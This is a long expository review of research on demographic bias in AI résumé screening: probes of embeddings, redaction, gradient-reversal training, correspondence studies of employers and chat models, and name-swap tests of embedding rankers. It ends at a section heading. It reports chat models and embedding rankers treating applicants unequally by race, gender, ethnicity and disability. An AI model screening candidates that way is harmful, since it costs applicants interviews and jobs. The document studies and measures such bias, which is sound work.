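To build a probe for gender, a tester takes resumes whose authors have stated their gender and runs them through the embedding model, which stays unchanged. The tester then trains a small classifier on most of the vectors. A common choice, logistic regression, has one weight for each number in the vector:

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the resume's vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until most women's resumes get a value above 0.5 and most men's get a value below it. If w is (0, 0, 2) and b is 0, a resume with the vector (4, 3, 1) gets 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88, so the probe predicts that the applicant is a woman. The tester then counts the correct predictions on resumes outside the training set.

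A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. With equal numbers of men and women, the chance level is 50%. If 60% of the resumes are women's, a probe that always predicts "woman" is right 60% of the time without detecting any trace of gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports 63% accuracy on letters without gendered names and pronouns, and 60% after the removal of further words that reveal gender. The study calls both figures better than chance. But before the further removal, the F1 score, which gives both genders equal weight, was only 57%. This may mean that the numbers of men and women were unequal, in which case 50% is the wrong chance level.

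Some studies avoid this problem by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen woman's resume gets a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man's. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, whatever the proportion of women's resumes in the sample.

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and checking whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it scores 80% on the real task and 75% on the arbitrary one, its success is weak evidence about what the embedding encodes. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a simple probe can miss what a more flexible one would find.

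### The clues that redaction leaves

Resumes contain many proxies, details that correlate with a group without naming it. A postcode can identify a neighbourhood where most residents share an ethnic background, and fluent Tamil can suggest a family's origins.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, looked for gender proxies in 709,000 real resumes from applicants to eight US technology firms. Men and women often do different jobs, which would make gender too easy to predict, so they paired each man with a woman who had similar experience, education and skills. On the 348,000 matched resumes, a classifier that only counted words predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links lowered this to 0.78, and removing words such as "salesman" and "sorority" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made no difference.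 A language model that read the full text of the same redacted resumes reached 0.82.

Words that pointed to men included "eagle", "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant". "Ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, pointed to women. So did "Grace" and "Hopper", presumably because of the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. The Greek letters in fraternity and sorority names also survived redaction, with "psi" and "tau" pointing to men and "zeta" and "gamma" to women. The verbs "founded" and "overhauled" pointed to men, and "organized" and "arranged" to women.

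Deleting more words from resumes helps hide gender only up to a point, because words that reveal it, such as "forklift" and "receptionist", also describe the applicant's work. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the words most predictive of gender in stages. They could lower the gender classifier's AUROC to about 0.7 before a separate model that predicted callbacks began to perform worse. After 40,000 deletions the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, but the callback model was useless. They used the original gender classifier throughout, and one trained on the shortened resumes might have relied on other clues.

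### When a language model has already seen the name

Redaction can also fail to hide gender when a chat model has already used the name to write the resume. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and had chat models write 40 resumes from each, each with a different German or Turkish name. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. On profiles held out of training, a word-counting classifier still predicted the gender of the deleted name with 82.5% accuracy for resumes written by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B.

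Much of this was due to the choice of a single noun. The models were more likely to use *Fachkraft*, the gender-neutral German word for a specialist, for women. GPT-4o-mini was more likely to use *Fachmann* for men, which the redaction rule changed to "Fach-mann/-frau". This hid the masculine ending but was still distinguishable from *Fachkraft*. Ethnicity was much harder to predict, with accuracies of 50% to 52% for the same three models.

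The ManpowerGroup pipeline could have the same weakness if the language model that summarises each resume receives the name, since the name could influence the summary's wording.

### Nine embedding models before and after redaction

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Lighvan and Houthuys directly probed embeddings from nine models, from the old GloVe word vectors to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They used FairCVdb, a dataset of 24,000 artificial CVs. Each CV combines a real online biography from the *Bias in Bios* collection with invented details of education, experience and languages (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023, *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*). Each biography comes in an original and a redacted version.

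The probes predicted gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies and 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy from the redacted ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for OpenAI's large model both before and after redaction. In all nine cases, the probe kept more than half of its advantage over guessing after redaction.

This probably overstates the leak an employer would face when filling one job. FairCVdb has equal numbers of men and women in each sector, but its healthcare sector combines nurses, physicians and surgeons. A probe that detects nursing vocabulary will often be right about gender, but an employer hiring a nurse compares nurses with other nurses. The probes also received the CVs' structured fields, so their accuracy can't be attributed to the embeddings alone.

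### Adversarial training with gradient reversal

Lighvan and Houthuys then tried to remove gender information by adversarial training, which trains two parts of a neural network against each other. The network was trained to predict each candidate's suitability score. FairCVdb's makers had lowered the women's scores to imitate biased recruiters, so a network that predicted those scores accurately would discriminate against women.

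The network combines the embedding with the other CV details into an internal vector. One branch predicts the suitability score from this vector, and another predicts gender. Training minimises

loss = score error + λ × gender error

where λ sets the importance of the gender branch. Normally, both parts of the loss would push the shared layers towards a more informative vector. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gender branch's training signal before it reaches those layers. The gender branch keeps trying to improve, while the shared layers change in whatever way makes its job harder.

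Suppose a small increase in one shared weight would reduce the score error by 0.2 and the gender error by 0.5. Ordinary training would increase the weight. Gradient reversal with λ = 1 subtracts the 0.5 from the 0.2, and because the result is negative, training decreases the weight. The score predictions get slightly worse, and gender becomes harder to predict.

The table shows the median result of the nine models. The impact ratio compares the numbers of men and women in each system's top 100, which is possible because the test set has equal numbers of each. The "best candidates" are the top 100 by FairCVdb's unbiased scores.

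| Biographies and training | Impact ratio | Best candidates found | Gap between men and women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 66% | 53 points |
| Original, adversarial | 0.56 | 77% | 31 points |
| Redacted | 0.72 | 73% | 15 points |
| Redacted, adversarial | 0.75 | 79% | 17 points |

Redaction alone improved fairness more than adversarial training alone. Using both helped find good candidates, but the effect on fairness was inconsistent, with the impact ratio rising for five models and falling for three. The ratio for OpenAI's smaller model fell from 0.92 to 0.67, though that means swapping only eight people in a shortlist of 100. Seven of the nine systems were below the four-fifths threshold with redaction alone, and seven were below it after adversarial training was added.

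In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on the same dataset. For a scoring system that used BERT embeddings, masking names and telltale words raised the ratio from 0.44 to 0.97, while adversarial training raised it to 0.85.

Lighvan and Houthuys did not train a new classifier to predict gender after the adversarial training, so it is unclear how much gender information was left. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a new classifier can recover information the adversarial branch misses. In an experiment with tweets, their adversarial branch predicted the author's race with only 49% accuracy, which suggested complete removal. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished vectors, reached 56%, and it reached 60% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

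Vendors can use this method if they train their own scorer or fine-tune the embedding model. An off-the-shelf embedding ranker has no training stage in which to apply it.

### Clubs, temples and languages in Singapore

The most detailed recent work on ethnic proxies tested text-generating models, not embedding models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated a resume without a name for each of 100 Singaporean job advertisements. They then made 40 further versions of each resume by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, which brought the total to 4,100 resumes. For example, one version lists Tamil, classical Indian dance and sewing traditional outfits, and another lists Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs.

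When asked to guess, the chat models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but not gender, on which it scored 0.474. Adding activities raised the gender score to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. The scores are high partly because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers. In the real resumes that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, removing hobbies barely affected the prediction of gender.

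Tan and colleagues also had 18 models choose between each marked resume and its unmarked original, with ties allowed, and score every resume separately. The Chinese and Caucasian versions generally did best and the Malay and Indian versions worst. On average, the best-placed group got the top score for a job about 6 percentage points more often than the worst-placed group.

In a follow-up with four models, the resumes differed only in the languages line. The Chinese version won most often in all four, but its lead over the weakest version ranged from 0.8 percentage points for a Mistral model to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. No advertisement required a particular language, but Mandarin can be useful at work in Singapore, so some of this preference might not be about ethnicity.

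### Chen and Xiao's test without the language clue

If languages were the main clue to ethnicity, an employer could delete that field. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested the other clues without them. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested other clues in *Beyond the Name* by listing English as the only language on every resume. They wrote 20 resumes for well-paid professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a short section on community involvement, activities and interests, which either suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or faint cues, or contained no such markers.

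Nine open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases overall. With explicit cues, every model was right every time, so deleting the language field is not enough when the remaining text contains such cues. A test using only explicit cues would also have shown no difference between the models. With faint cues, the recovery rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 8.6% to 69.0%. Random guessing among five groups would be right 20% of the time, so at least one model did worse than chance.

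Chen and Xiao then tested whether these cues affected choices between two resumes. Over 41,717 comparisons, they varied the order of the resumes and whether the model could declare a tie. When they forbade ties, the selection rate for one group was 0.39 times that of the Anglo comparison group. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

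A forced choice can produce such a ratio even when a model has almost no preference. Suppose it scores 94 of 100 pairs as equal and favors the Anglo resume in four of the other six. If it must choose every time and a trivial tendency decides the 94 ties, the Anglo resumes might win 72 to 28, a ratio of 0.39. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 51 to 49, a ratio of 0.96.

The models in Chen and Xiao's experiment mainly favoured whichever resume came first. They also favoured resumes with the extra section, which the study attributes to completeness. Completeness explains less well why resumes won 64.8% of the time when that section had no ethnic cues and only 58.8% to 63.4% when it did, since both kinds were complete. The difference may reflect a small real preference for resumes without ethnic cues, alongside the artefacts of order and completeness.

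In the last test, the models saw one resume at a time with the job description. Most models recommended every candidate for the shortlist. Any effect of ethnicity on the scores that was common to the models was below 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao caution that these outcomes were too coarse to detect faint effects, so the result rules out a large average penalty but not a small one.

The two studies reached different conclusions about outcomes even though both allowed ties. Tan and colleagues used more conspicuous markers, varied the languages and included large commercial models, any of which could explain the difference.

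### What may carry over to embedding rankers

Any model that processes a redacted resume has access to the clues left in its text, so the finding that redacted prose can reveal ethnicity should also apply to embedding rankers. It is less certain how much of this information the embedding retains. When Parasurama and Sedoc averaged the word embeddings for each redacted resume, a probe had an AUROC of only 0.68, compared with 0.82 for the language model given the full text. Those embeddings were old. Today's embeddings may retain more, but neither Tan and colleagues nor Chen and Xiao probed any.

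The preference for the first resume shouldn't carry over to an embedding ranker, because it scores each resume separately. But the disappearance of the 0.39 ratio is less reassuring for an embedding ranker than for a chat model. Cosine similarities have many decimal places and almost never tie, so every ranking is a forced choice. If a trivial difference in wording consistently lowers one group's scores, that group's resumes will rank below otherwise identical ones.

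### Why a probe cannot settle the matter

Models often encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for the task, but probes still distinguished past from present in the models' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors.

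Peña, Fierrez and colleagues trained one hiring scoring system on FairCVdb's unbiased scores and another on the scores that penalised women. Men made up 48.6% of the first system's top 500 and 69.4% of the second's. Both systems used the same unchanged BERT embeddings, so a probe for gender would have been equally accurate on both, and its result would have been a false alarm for the first.

A more direct test removes the information and checks whether the decisions change. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 version by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted the directions in the vectors that a probe relied on and, as a control, the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much the property mattered for the task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via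 Interpretability* (2025) applied a related technique to chat models that screened candidates. The models' interview rates had differed by up to 12% between groups. Editing the internal directions associated with race and gender usually reduced the difference to below 1%, so these models were evidently using the information.

A probe result close to chance does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a ranker shortlists seven men and three women, an impact ratio of 0.43. Someone who guessed that everyone on the shortlist was a man and everyone else was a woman would be right about 7 men and 97 women, or 52% of the 200 applicants. Redaction that lowered a probe's accuracy from 99% to 52% would look successful, but the employer could still be shortlisting more than twice as many men as women.

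## Correspondence studies of human employers and chat models

A probe can show that an embedding contains an applicant's gender, but not whether gender affects the decision. Economists were using correspondence studies to test decisions long before anyone ranked resumes by embeddings. Researchers submit resumes that are alike in qualifications but differ in a demographic signal, usually the name, and compare the outcomes. They first used this method on human employers, and many tests of hiring software now copy it.

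### Why the names have to be random

Suppose a company calls back 10% of its White applicants and 6% of its Black applicants. The gap might come from discrimination or from differences between the resumes. Researchers can adjust for education and experience, but they have much less information than the employer (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*). Two applicants who look alike to a researcher may have looked quite different to the recruiter.

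Random assignment gets around this. Every resume has two possible results: what the employer would do if the name at the top were Emily Walsh, and what the same employer would do if it were Lakisha Washington. An experimenter sees only one of them, because an employer who received the same resume twice would notice. But if a coin toss decides which name goes on which resume, the name is unrelated to everything else on the page, apart from accidents that even out in a large sample. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, resumes with White names listed 7.86 years of experience on average and resumes with Black names listed 7.83. In both groups, 72% had a college degree. The effect of the name is then a subtraction:

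average effect = callback rate with White names − callback rate with Black names

This result is an average over the jobs in the experiment, so it doesn't prove that any one employer discriminated. It also measures the effect of names, since nobody can assign race at random. The Black women's names in the experiment belonged to 7.1% of Black girls born in Massachusetts in the late 1970s, and the Black men's names to 3.1% of Black boys. Employers may respond differently to Black applicants with other names, such as Anne.

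### Boston and Chicago, 2001 to 2002

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They usually sent two stronger and two weaker resumes to each, and gave one of each kind a Black name and the other a White name. Of the 4,870 resumes, those with White names received a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 points, so a White name raised it about as much as eight more years of experience.

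For 83% of the advertisements, none of the fictitious applicants heard back. Employers favoured the White applicants in 8.4% of cases and the Black applicants in 3.5%. Each employer received only four resumes, so a callback to Greg and none to Jamal could easily be chance. A pattern appears only in the total over many employers.

### A few firms behind much of the gap

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied repeatedly to the same firms to identify which ones discriminate. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, from each of 108 very large employers. They sent each job up to eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one White name. Of 83,643 applications, employers responded within 30 days to 25.1% of those with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after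 adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics.

The two experiments have very different impact ratios. The Boston and Chicago figures give 6.45 / 9.65 = 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold, while the newer ones give 23.0 / 25.1 = 0.92, well above it. The gaps in percentage points are much closer to each other, but the large employers responded to a much larger share of applicants, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Someone who applied only the four-fifths rule to the combined results of the 108 firms would have found no reason to investigate.

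The 20% of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one firm in 23.

The gender results show that pooling data across firms can hide bias at individual ones. Overall, employers contacted men and women about equally often, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap varied more between firms than the race gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 1.9.

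### Class, quality and the missing job offer

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers who rejected applicants with names like Lakisha were reacting to social class. Among mothers who gave their daughters one of the experiment's Black names, 61% had finished high school, compared with 92% for the White names. But within each combination of race and sex, names with less educated mothers tended to get more callbacks, though none of the four correlations was statistically significant. For example, 31% of Latonyas had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 77% of Aishas, but Latonya got callbacks 9.1% of the time and Aisha 2.2%.

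That test was weak because it had only about 200 resumes per woman's name and 70 per man's. Kline and colleagues had many more applications and also found no detectable difference between first names of the same race and sex. This is good evidence against the idea that employers judge each name by its social background. It is weaker evidence against the idea that employers assume everyone with a distinctively Black name is poor, because such employers would treat Latonya and Aisha alike. They would still be treating applicants unequally by name, whatever their reason.

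The result may also depend on how good the resumes are. Suppose two employers both expect a pair of applicants to be equally good, at 60 out of 100, but are less sure about the second. They think the first could be anywhere from 50 to 70, and the second anywhere from 40 to 80. An employer who wants someone who might exceed 75 will call only the second applicant, while one who can't risk anybody below 45 will call only the first. Experiments on these employers would find opposite gaps, even though both hold the same beliefs about the applicants.

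In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the callback gap between White and Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points for weaker resumes and 4.1 for stronger ones, because better credentials helped White applicants noticeably but Black applicants hardly at all. Resume quality therefore affected the size of the gap but not its direction, at least among resumes that all suited the job. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment like theirs may miss bias at other qualification levels.

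Both experiments measured callbacks rather than hiring or pay, because fictitious applicants can't attend interviews. This is the hardest objection to answer, although Kline and colleagues cite Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020) as evidence that unequal treatment at the callback stage predicts later hiring decisions.

An applicant who hears nothing also doesn't learn whether software filtered out the resume, a recruiter skipped it or a manager turned it down. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gap varied little between the outside vendors whose software ran the firms' hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between firms. This comparison would not detect a bias common to all the vendors, and the experiment ended before employers began using chat models in hiring.

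### Fourteen chat models as recruiters

A tester who replaces the employer with a chat model can submit the same resume under two names and see both results. The tester also knows which stage of hiring is being tested. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, matching the mix of firms in the earlier field experiment, and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

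Each model compared 24,024 pairs in the race test, and thirteen also compared 48,048 pairs of men and women. In the table, positive gaps favour White applicants or men, and negative gaps favour Black applicants or women. Gaps in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
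| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
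| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants. Of the twelve models released from 2024 on, nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and three had no racial gap. The gaps for Gemini and Grok were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the other models favoured women and two had no gender gap.

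Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as more biased than human employers because they give the gap in the field experiment as 1.6 points. The experiment's headline figure is 2.1 points, so the model and the employers were about equally biased. The gaps in the other direction are also modest, with an impact ratio of about 0.93 even for Llama 3.1 8B.

Gao and colleagues suspect the direction changed because of post-training, the stage in which developers adjust how a finished language model responds to people. They didn't test this, and one model is weak evidence for a claim about every model built in 2023. An employer also can't predict a model's behaviour from its age or maker. Meta released its two Llama models four months apart, and one had the largest racial gap of the newer models while the other had none. Chat models don't favour every minority either. When Tan and colleagues tested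 them in Singapore, the Malay and Indian versions of resumes did worst.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. The models saw the firm, job title, location and date of each advertisement but no duties or requirements, so they had little to compare the applicant's qualifications with. Also, GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the profiles were of the same kind. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

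### When the average gap is zero

GPT-oss-120b showed almost no racial gap overall, but in 2,803 pairs (11.7%) it gave different answers to two applicants who differed only in name. It favoured the White applicant in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421. These differences nearly cancel out in the average, but individual applicants could still lose interviews. Some of the differences may reflect inconsistency in the model's answers, and others a preference for one particular name over another. The study did not compare pairs of White names, which would have helped to separate these effects from race.

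A model can also judge groups by different standards even when the average difference in their scores is zero. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, all from the freelance marketplace Malt, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented software developers against 16 projects. The profiles covered every combination of the attributes tested, including European and Arabic first names, and the model rated each developer's chance of being hired from 0 to 10. On average, an Arabic name changed the score by 0.001, which is effectively zero.

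An Arabic-named man who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 lower than his European-named equivalent. When both men had too little experience, the model penalised the Arabic-named man by 0.071 less, which put him slightly ahead. When neither had a track record on the platform, it penalised him by 0.068 more, and he fell further behind. These effects are tiny next to the 2.25 points that any candidate lost for having too little experience, but they can reorder candidates near a shortlist cutoff, and a test of average scores would miss them.

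### Disability-related honours on a CV

Names can't signal most disabilities, so Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues used achievements to signal them in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). They took the CV of one of the researchers, a computer science graduate student, and made six enhanced versions. Each added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a student society membership, all connected with disability in general or with a particular disability. They then asked GPT-4 to rank each enhanced CV against the original for a student research job, ten times per version.

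The enhanced CV was stronger and should always have ranked first, but GPT-4 put it first in only 15 of 60 comparisons. The version that mentioned autism never ranked first, and the one that mentioned deafness did so once. A customised GPT-4 given instructions about inclusion and disability justice ranked the enhanced CV first in 37 of 60 comparisons. The version that mentioned deafness now ranked first nine times, while the one that mentioned depression stayed at two.

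The two CVs differed in more than one signal, so this comparison was less controlled than a name swap. GPT-4's explanations often cited a narrow research focus or too much advocacy, so it may have been penalising activism as well as disability. Glazko and colleagues found in a separate check that it did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so the extra entries alone don't explain the result. The study used one CV, one job and a model that developers have long since replaced. Given the reversal that Gao and colleagues found on race, the result shouldn't be assumed to hold for a current model, which would need its own test.

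### What a name swap leaves out

A correspondence study isolates the effect of a name by giving both groups' resumes the same schools, careers and wording. This is also the method's main limitation, because real groups of applicants differ in these respects. A name swap therefore can't detect adverse impact that comes from differences such as career breaks.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to put the differences back in. They generated 60,884 resumes for five occupations, from nurses to construction labourers, using US population data. Education and place of residence came from a census survey, years of experience from a long-running household study, and names from official records. Men and women in the dataset therefore differ in education and experience roughly as real workers do. Chat models scored each resume from 0 to 100 for its occupation, and the researchers divided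 the effect of gender on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education level and years of experience, and the proxies are name and state of residence. The total effect is the average score if everyone were a man minus the average if everyone were a woman, with education, experience and the rest changing to match. To measure the effect through qualifications, Yu, Park and Moon change only the qualifications from the women's typical values to the men's and hold everything else fixed. The result can depend on whether the proxies have already been changed, so they calculate it both ways and take the average. The direct effect is what remains of the total effect after subtracting the effects through qualifications and proxies.

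GPT-4o mini gave male and female software developers practically the same scores, with a total effect of −0.03. But qualifications raised men's scores by 1.63 points relative to women's, while the proxies lowered them by 0.78 and the direct effect lowered them by another 0.88. An auditor who compared average scores would report no difference, one who swapped names would probably find a bias towards women, and one who looked only at qualifications would find an advantage for men. A direct and an indirect effect cancelled out in this way in 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and attribute.

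The meaning of a direct effect is less clear here. Yu, Park and Moon found one in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph, and they interpret it as the model inferring gender or race from the rest of the resume. But these resumes came from a fixed template, and once the name, state, education and experience are the same, nothing in the text depends on gender. The estimation also sorts first names into only three gender groups (typically male, typically female and neutral), so the direct effect may include some information from the names. Adding the direct and proxy effects is safer. For the software developers, this gives −1.66 against +1.63, so the effects still nearly cancel.

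Yu, Park and Moon acknowledge that the choice of what counts as a qualification is also debatable. Years of experience may reflect earlier discrimination, and an employer who relied on them in court would have to show that the job required them. The dataset also can't be used to study differences in wording, because the template gave men and women the same phrases. Parasurama and Sedoc found that in real resumes, men and women with similar experience write differently.

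### From chat models to embedding rankers

Results from one chat prompt don't necessarily carry over to another. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank profiles side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, skills and demographic details both had a larger effect. Switching from a chat model to an embedding ranker is a bigger change than that, so chat-model results can't be assumed to apply to embedding rankers.

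Embedding models are trained differently from chat models. Contrastive training has no stage at which developers correct a model's treatment of applicants. If post-training explains why newer chat models stopped favouring White names, an embedding model that never went through it might still favour them. This is only a possibility, since none of the fourteen models was an embedding model, but it is reason enough not to cite Gao and colleagues in defence of an embedding ranker. There is also no evidence that written instructions like those in the disability experiment would have the same effect on a cosine similarity.

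Gemma 4 gave both members of a pair the same yes-or-no answer 97.7% of the time, because a slight preference seldom turns a "yes" into a "no". An embedding ranker almost never produces ties, so it would put one of the two resumes ahead nearly every time. Gao and colleagues' models could also answer from a job title alone, whereas the effect of a name in an embedding ranker can depend on the full wording of the advertisement.

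The methods of these studies transfer to embedding models more easily than their findings do. Yu, Park and Moon note that cosine similarity could replace the chat model's score in their analysis, though they didn't try it. Name swaps need even less adjustment. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on the same resumes and had embedding models rank them.

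## Experiments on which groups an embedding ranker selects

The best-known evidence that embedding rankers favour White applicants is a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan. They put Black and White, male and female names on the same resumes and counted which names reached the shortlist. White names came out ahead in most tests. When they used less common White names instead, Black names came out ahead more often.

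### From 554 resumes to 27 tests

Wilson and Caliskan tested the embedding models E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three are based on the language model Mistral-7B, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5-mistral, so they could share a bias that came from a common base model.

The resumes and job descriptions came from two public collections. A US government tool assigned each text an occupation code, and Wilson and Caliskan kept the nine occupations with at least 20 resumes and 20 job descriptions. That left 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions, spread unevenly across the occupations. Accountants and auditors had 133 resumes, and secondary school teachers had 20.

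Every fictitious applicant had the surname Williams, which is about as common among Black Americans as among White ones. Wilson and Caliskan took the first names from a database of names rated by how strongly they suggest a racial group. They chose 120 names, with 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and 40 more White names for a later check.

They then made 80 copies of each resume, one per name, so the 20 teacher resumes became 1,600 documents. For each teaching job, the model ranked those documents by cosine similarity, and the top 10%, or 160, counted as the shortlist. For each accounting job, the shortlist had 1,064 places.

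The last step was a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if names made no difference. The pool holds equal numbers of Black and White names, so each group should get half the places. If one group gets a places and the other gets b, the test statistic is

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If White names took 95 of 160 places and Black names took 65, χ² would be 30² / 160 = 5.6, which is significant. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison.

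### Which names came out ahead

The table gives the share of tests in which each group had significantly more places. The last three rows come from variations on the main experiment.

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male / female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
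| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White / Black names, less common White names | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| White / Black names, name and job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| Male / female names, name and job title only | 51.9% | 33.3% | 14.8% |

Black men had the most consistent disadvantage, with White men ahead of them in all 27 tests. Among women, the results were mixed and the racial pattern was much weaker. A test of race alone would have hidden this contrast because it combines men and women.

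The results also differed by model. In the main race comparison, Black names came out ahead only with E5-mistral, and in the main gender comparison, female names came out ahead only with GritLM.

The results did not match the make-up of each occupation's workforce. The models favored female names in a test for engineers, 15% of whom are women in the US, but in none for human resources workers, 77% of whom are women. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as defaults in every occupation, rather than applying stereotypes about particular jobs.

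Two of the percentages, 8.6% and 6.3%, cannot be shares of 27 tests, because they would equal 2.3 and 1.7 tests. The 85.1% could be 23 tests (85.19%) with the last digit cut off, and the abstract of the version that Wilson and Caliskan published in conference proceedings in October 2024 still gives that figure. Together, the three percentages fit 81 tests better, since 69, 7 and 5 out of 81 come to 85.2%, 8.6% and 6.2%. The paper mentions preferences "at any threshold", so this row may combine three shortlist cutoffs, but that is a guess. The other rows all match whole numbers of tests, allowing for rounding, and the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion about race.

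### A conflict in the gender results

A more serious problem is that the gender results reverse when the races are combined. Within the same race, women's names were ahead of men's in 25 tests (7 for White names and 18 for Black names) and behind in 9. When Wilson and Caliskan combined the races, men's names were ahead in 14 tests and women's in 3.

This is possible, because the top 10% of a mixed pool has a different cutoff from the top 10% of Black names alone. But Wilson and Caliskan attribute the gender differences largely to a preference for Black women over Black men, which should have pushed the combined result towards women. GritLM was the only model to favour women in the combined tests, yet it favoured Black men over Black women more often than any other model did.

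The average similarities conflict in the same way. For "miscellaneous managers", men's names scored significantly higher overall, but White women's names scored higher than White men's, and Black women's higher than Black men's. With equal numbers of names in each group, these three results can't all be true of the same model, though they may come from different models.

Swapped male and female labels in one of the analyses would explain all of this. Wilson and Caliskan's code is public, so someone could check. Until someone does, the finding that these models favour men looks much less reliable than the finding about race.

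### What the top 10% contains

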